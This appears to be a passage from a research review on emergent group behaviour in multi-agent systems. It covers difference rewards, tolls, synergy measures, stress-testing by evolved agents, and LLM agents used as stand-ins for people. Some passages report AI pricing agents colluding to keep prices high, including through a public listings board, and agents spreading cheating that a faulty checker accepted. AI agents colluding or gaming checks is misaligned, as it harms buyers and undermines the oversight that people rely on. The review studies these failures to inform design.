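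Large groups of copies can also succeed. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat proof were copies of one model, and they worked under several layers of safety controls, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe.

However, developers already build teams from copies of one model and let them share code and notes. The results on sameness and copying apply most directly to such teams and are weaker evidence about markets where many companies use different agents, although pricing agents that run on the same model can already keep prices high.

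Mixing models does not necessarily make a group safer. In Emergence World's mixed town, seven of the ten agents died, while all the agents in the Claude and Gemini towns survived. Flint and colleagues tested only groups made up of copies of a single model, but their results suggest that mixtures would be hard to predict. Individually, four models had almost the same preference between "her" and "his", yet for two of the models, groups of copies settled on "her", and for the other two they settled on "his".

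Adding well-behaved agents is not enough either if they stay silent. Vaid planted honest agents, which made up a quarter of the networks. On the problem where cheating spread, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents said nothing and 12% when they posted warnings.

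## What the cases have in common and how group behaviour can be designed

Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating, much as pheromone evaporation helps an ant algorithm abandon a poor route. Both weaken feedback that would otherwise keep strengthening a bad choice. The table describes all eight cases in the same terms. The goal listed is the designer's or user's, except in the pricing row, where it is the buyers'.

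| Case | Local rule | Feedback | Goal | What emerged | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ant trails** | Prefer the path with more pheromone | Traffic adds pheromone, which attracts traffic | A short path | Usually a short path, sometimes a poor one | Evaporation, limits on pheromone, ants that leave the trail |
| **Majority vote on a ring** | Look up the next state from seven cells | Each change alters what neighbouring cells read | Every cell shows the majority | Frozen blocks, or one block that spreads | Moving boundaries, or two rules in sequence |
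| **Evolved robots** | Turn sensor readings into movements | Higher scores bring more offspring | Joint work and useful signals | Robots that avoided joint work or hid food | Teams of copies, rewards for helpers |
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma** | Choose a move from past moves | Each move affects the partner's next one | Mutual cooperation | Often lasting defection or retaliation | Long games, forgiveness, contracts |
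| **Shared resource** | Decide how much to take | Taking more leaves less to grow back | A lasting supply | Often collapse | Talk, monitoring, fines, a common reserve |
| **Pricing programs** | Choose the price with the best expected profit | A price cut provokes another | Competitive prices | High prices | Nothing reliable, though more sellers weaken the effect |
| **Software and proof teams** | Pick a task and change shared work | Finished work helps or blocks others | A working program or proof | Duplicated work, waiting, neglected hard tasks | Separate tasks, planners, automatic tests |
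| **Copying among agents** | Follow what team-mates do | Each copy is a further example | Good joint decisions | Groundless agreement, spreading cheating | Early warnings, reversed approval |

In every row, members respond to the results of earlier actions, such as a trail, a price or a team-mate's accepted solution. The same kind of feedback can help or harm, depending on what it strengthens. Whether a remedy from one row will work in another depends on the members' interests, whether they adapt, and whether anyone can check the result.

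### Interests, adaptation and checks

Group members that share a goal may need only better information or a better division of work, but if their interests conflict, their payoffs usually have to change. Some groups need both kinds of change, like the simulated ants that became altruistic under team selection but still coordinated badly.

Test results go out of date when a group's members adapt. A rule table that classifies 86% of random rings correctly will still do so next year. But the pricing programs colluded much less just after they met new partners, so a test at that moment would have suggested that collusion was no longer a problem. If members learn, or users can switch to another assistant, a designer has to test how the group changes over time.

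A reliable check lets a group use members that often make mistakes. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem could try bad proofs at little risk, because Lean rejected them. The groups of four agents that had to choose between job candidates had no such check, and most groups agreed on the worse candidate. A faulty check can be worse than none. The check in Vaid's experiments rejected honest solutions and accepted cheats.

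### Five ways to find a local rule

Copying nature gives the designer a rule that already works somewhere. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (Casadei, 2023) lists surveys of search methods based on ants, honey bees, bats and fireflies. But the natural rule solves the animal's problem, so programmers had to speed up pheromone evaporation and give their simulated ants a memory before the method could plan tours. *On Engineering and Emergence* (Fromm) points out that imitation can only transfer solutions that already exist.

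Cursor's developers settled on separate planner and worker roles by trial and error. This method is practical when developers can quickly spot a bad arrangement, but they can seldom tell which change made the difference.

Automated search carries out many more trials, and its results depend on how the designer scores them. In *Towards Evolutionary Emergence*, Bremer and Lehnhoff evolved a program for a swarm of particles meant to find the lowest point of any mathematical function. When they trained it on a single function, the evolved program contained the answer. When they used several functions, the swarm learned to move along a path through all their lowest points. It began to search only after the researchers shifted each function by a random amount, and even then it behaved much like a random search until they also rewarded features such as steady improvement. On one standard function,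 the finished swarm's error was a third of random search's, but more than a hundred times that of an established swarm method designed by hand.

Derivation works back from the target to the rules, as TERMES does from a building plan. It can provide a proof, but someone must be able to state the target exactly.

Changing incentives or institutions alters the consequences of members' actions but not the rules they follow. It is often the only option when members belong to different owners. Contracts between language models worked this way, as did the common reserve at the shrinking lake. But somebody needs the authority to enforce the new arrangement, and members may respond in ways the designer did not expect.

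### Fromm's case for experiment

Fromm argues that there is no general recipe for designing emergent behaviour. Finding a simple rule behind a complex pattern is the central problem of all science, and no procedure guarantees a discovery. An artificial group can be so complex that it has laws of its own. Designers should therefore study it as scientists study nature, by proposing a rule, predicting what the group will do, running the experiment and revising the rule.

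John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing cellular automaton whose cells have 29 states, and Edgar Codd later found one with eight. Each began with simple behaviours that he thought he could combine into larger parts. Codd then filled in the rule table piece by piece and went back whenever a partial rule had unwanted consequences. Von Neumann relied on reasoning and a few cases worked out by hand, while Codd used a computer. Fromm doubts that this approach counts as a method, since it depends on experience and imagination and may never produce a solution.

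Fromm goes too far in calling simulation the only major way to get from local rules to group behaviour. The earlier proofs for TERMES and for Fukś's pair of rules cover more cases than any series of experiments could. Theory can also show that a search is pointless, as the proof that no perfect two-state rule exists does.

The broader claim still holds, however, because each of these derivations needed its own idea and solves one kind of problem. The proofs also assume that members never make mistakes, whereas the thousand Kilobots did.

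Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Fromm cites Bedau's account of weak emergence, under which behaviour is not emergent if a proof can predict it without a simulation. No successful derivation could therefore count against Fromm. But an engineer has no reason to prefer behaviour that is emergent in this sense, and it is better if a designer can prove that simple rules will produce the right structure.

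### Difference rewards

If members learn from a reward, a designer can sometimes derive the reward and let them find the rules themselves. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, propose paying each member i

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

where G is the group's score and G₋ᵢ is the score with the member's contribution removed. They named this the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film, in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. The usual name is now difference reward.

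Suppose ten drivers can choose between two roads. The first always takes 10 minutes, and the second takes as many minutes as it has drivers. The group's score is the total travel time with a minus sign, so less time means a higher score:

| Drivers on the second road | Minutes for each of them | Total for all ten drivers | Minutes each of them adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 4 | 76 | 7 |
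| **5** | 5 | 75 | 9 |
| **6** | 6 | 76 | 11 |
| **9** | 9 | 91 | 17 |
| **10** | 10 | 100 | 19 |

A selfish driver compares only the minutes in the second column with the 10 minutes on the first road. If eight drivers are on the second road, a ninth saves a minute by joining them. The tenth needs 10 minutes on either road. Nine or ten drivers therefore end up on the second road, and the total is 91 or 100 minutes.

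Under difference rewards, each driver loses one point for every minute in the last column. When n drivers use the second road, each adds n minutes of travel time and delays each of the other n − 1 drivers by a minute, for a total of 2n − 1. A driver on the first road always adds 10. The fifth driver therefore chooses the second road and loses 9 points instead of 10, but a sixth would lose 11 there and stays on the first. Five drivers use each road, and the total falls to 75 minutes, the lowest possible.

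The method works because G₋ᵢ does not depend on what member i does. Any change in i's action therefore changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount, so a member can raise its own reward only by raising the group's score. It is not enough for individual scores to add up to the group's score, because the selfish drivers' times also add up to the total and the drivers still crowd onto one road.

Rewarding every member with the full group score would also align their interests, but it makes learning harder. A driver who makes a good change may see the total get worse because two others made bad changes at the same time. Subtracting G₋ᵢ removes much of this noise. In the terms of *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, the difference reward is meant to be both "factored", meaning that raising it always benefits the whole system, and "learnable", meaning that a learning program can easily discover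 how to raise it.

The same calculation explains Braess' paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, six drivers split evenly between two routes, and each has a travel time of 83. A new link then connects the routes. The first driver to use it would cut their own time to 81 but add a total of 28 to the other drivers' times. Selfish drivers use it anyway, and everyone's travel time rises to 92. Under difference rewards, the first driver to use the link would lose 26 points, so the even split would remain stable.

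Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks. Conventional routers had exact load data for every router and sent each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet. Learning routers with difference rewards had only rough cost estimates, but they almost always avoided Braess' paradox. Routing costs were up to 32% higher with the conventional routers.

### What the method needs to know

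To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a score for the whole group and a way to get the score the group would have without one member. A formula is enough for the ten drivers. Wolpert and Tumer set the member's recorded actions and everything those actions affected to zero, without working out how the other members would have reacted. This requires no model of the system, but the designer must still know which events the member affected. In their routing experiments, they used an estimate they called "rather poor".

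Another option is to replay events without the member's actions. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents a simulator in which eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a fire that spreads partly at random. After each step, the program replays it once for each agent, leaving out that agent's firefighting but keeping the same random events. The burn score, which measures how long the land burned, fell from 26.6% with a shared reward to 20.9% with difference rewards based on these replays. A simpler reward for treating land on or next to the fire did worse than difference rewards in all eight pairs of runs.

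Most real situations cannot be replayed, so many methods train a neural network to estimate each member's contribution. In the wildfire simulator, agents trained with such estimates did no better than agents trained with a shared reward. Four of the networks predicted the team's result well but overestimated the effect of single actions by a factor of 9 to 42. Chance affects a fire far more than one agent's action does, so a network can predict the team's result accurately while badly misjudging each agent's contribution.

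Teams of language models are easier to replay, because the text written so far determines their state. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration (2026)* calculates an agent's credit by removing that agent and keeping the others fixed. According to *The Trace Is the State (2026)*, this method covers only a chain of two agents. Another approach removes or replaces single messages, but *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces (2026)* warns that it needs more computation as the number of messages and the length of the exchange grow.

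### Where difference rewards fail

Difference rewards give poor guidance when a task needs several members at once. If a token takes two robots to push, a robot that arrives first and waits gets no credit, since removing it would change nothing. If three robots push the same token, removing any one still leaves enough, so none gets credit. D++, a method Moghaddasi describes, addresses the first problem by adding imagined copies of a robot and measuring how the score would change.

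A group can also get stuck. Suppose two drivers each live near a different bridge. Crossing a bridge takes 10 minutes if one car uses it and 20 minutes per car if both do, and driving to the farther bridge adds 15 minutes. If each driver uses the nearer bridge, their total is 20 minutes. If each uses the other's bridge, both need 25 minutes, and the total is 50. A selfish driver would then switch to the nearer bridge and save 5 minutes. But the switch would delay the other driver by 10 minutes and raise the total to 55, so a driver given difference rewards would not switch. The robots that signalled poison were stuck in a similar way.

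Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, calculated how serious this can be. A road toll equal to the delay each driver causes has the same effect as a difference reward. Economists measure the worst case with the price of anarchy, which is the highest total delay at any equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. For the ten drivers without tolls, it is 100/75, or 1.33. Across all networks in which delays grow linearly with traffic, it can reach 2.5 without tolls and 3 with them. The tolls make the best outcome an equilibrium, but they also allow worse equilibria than before.

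Paccagnan and colleagues also used linear programming to derive tolls that minimise the worst case. The toll on each road depends only on how that road's delay grows with traffic. The price of anarchy falls to 2.012, almost as low as the 2 achieved by earlier tolls that required knowledge of the whole network and its users. Here too, designers derived a local rule from a global target, but a guarantee of at most about twice the lowest possible total delay is far weaker than the proof for TERMES.

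### Testing whether cooperation did the work

A group may succeed with little help from cooperation. One way to test this is to cut communication between the members, as Dorigo and Gambardella did with their simulated ants, but it is hard to do so without changing anything else. Members trained with messages may do badly without them simply because they never learned to work alone, so a fair test retrains them without the channel. Cutting one channel can also leave another open. The pricing agents that lost their private messages still matched prices through a public listings board. When members may be cooperating through threats, forcing a price cut or a similar disturbance reveals more than cutting their communication.

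A fair comparison between a team and independent agents gives both the same budget, as Kim and colleagues did in their study of agent teams. Suppose one agent solves a type of task 30% of the time, and a team of five solves it 70% of the time. If five agents worked separately, their errors were unrelated and a reliable check picked out any correct answer, they would succeed in 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of cases, so the team's discussions would have made the result worse. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so the real figure for separate agents would be lower, and only an experiment can show by how much.

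A third approach measures how the members' actions fit together. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), groups of ten agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If all ten always guess the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so to reach a target such as 53 they need to respond differently to the same feedback.

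Riedl's measure uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and they succeed if their choices differ. Neither choice alone helps to predict success, but together they determine it. Information available only from the combination is called synergy, and information that several members each provide is called redundancy. One of Riedl's tests calculates

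S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is the guess of agent k, t is the round and I is the mutual information. A positive S means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their information is added up. Redundancy can hide synergy in this test, because the sum counts shared information once for every agent that has it.

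To rule out chance, Riedl compared the results with data shuffled in two ways. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, and the other shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to each other. In 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, average synergy was above zero with all three prompts tested. The agents' guesses became clearly aligned with the group's goal only when the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do.

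The finding depends on pooling many groups, because in one main test only about 3.5% of them passed the usual 5% threshold on their own, which is no more than chance would produce. The prompts did not significantly change how often groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, although groups that had both did better. Riedl did not compare the groups with a single agent. One agent could have found the number easily by repeatedly halving the range, so a group can show synergy on a task that does not need a group.

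*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that behaviour should be called emergent only if it shows synergy, so that such claims can be disproved. Riedl and Rosas concede that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or how far ahead to predict it, and that a full analysis becomes impractical with six or more variables. They also describe a trade-off for designers between redundancy and synergy. Redundancy makes a group robust because other members still have the information if one fails, whereas losing one member can destroy synergy.

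### Evolving agents that look for failures

Ordinary tests show how a group behaves in situations the tester thought of. Kidney and Denzinger, in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, instead evolved test agents that search for situations where the group fails. They tried this on a student team's robots, which dig out survivors in a simulated city after an earthquake. Some survivors need two or more robots digging at once.

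Each world contained two student robots and two test robots. A test robot was much simpler than the robots it tested, since it only carried out a fixed list of 50 actions. The program played each pair of lists against the student robots, kept the best and changed or combined them, often just before a moment at which the students had scored. One search looked for partners that helped the students as much as possible, and another for partners that kept their score low. These are the scores in three of the six worlds:

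| World | Student team alone | With a second copy of the team | With helpful test robots | With hostile test robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First small world** | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| **Third small world** | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| **Third random world** | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

In the two small worlds, when a hostile robot came near, the student robots did not even try to dig out survivors they could have reached alone. After a while they stopped doing anything, although they had enough time and energy to continue. In the other worlds, they detected that no help was coming and worked alone.

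Each search used only seven pairs of lists over ten generations and still took about five hours. A search this small can find a failure, but finding none would not show that a group is safe. The coevolved tests for density classification followed the same principle, except that the rules improved in response. Testers could test teams of language models this way by evolving the messages or work records that one team-mate contributes, although each trial would take much more computation than a simulated rescue.

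### A group that resembles people only on average

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people to predict how a group will behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine openly available models with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on two networks. One was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between two and 16 neighbours each. The researchers called the two moves green and brown to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

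The models behaved very differently from one another. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human results. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. Part of this agreement comes from choosing the best of nine models on the same grid data. The match was also only approximate, since people on the grid cooperated in 36.8% of their moves and the model's agents in 29.1%.

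The agents matched people less well in individual behaviour. Some people cooperated often and others hardly ever, while the agents were much more alike. On the grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.170 for people and 0.069 for the agents. On the irregular network, the language model matched the distribution among people less closely than a simulation in which every player cooperated at random, at the average human rate.

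The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from how people did. After cooperating on the grid, agents and people in the same situation differed by an average of 39 percentage points in their chance of cooperating again. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data, but did not correct these reactions. Anyone using the simulation to predict the effect of a new rule, such as a fine for defecting, would be relying on the behaviour it reproduced worst.
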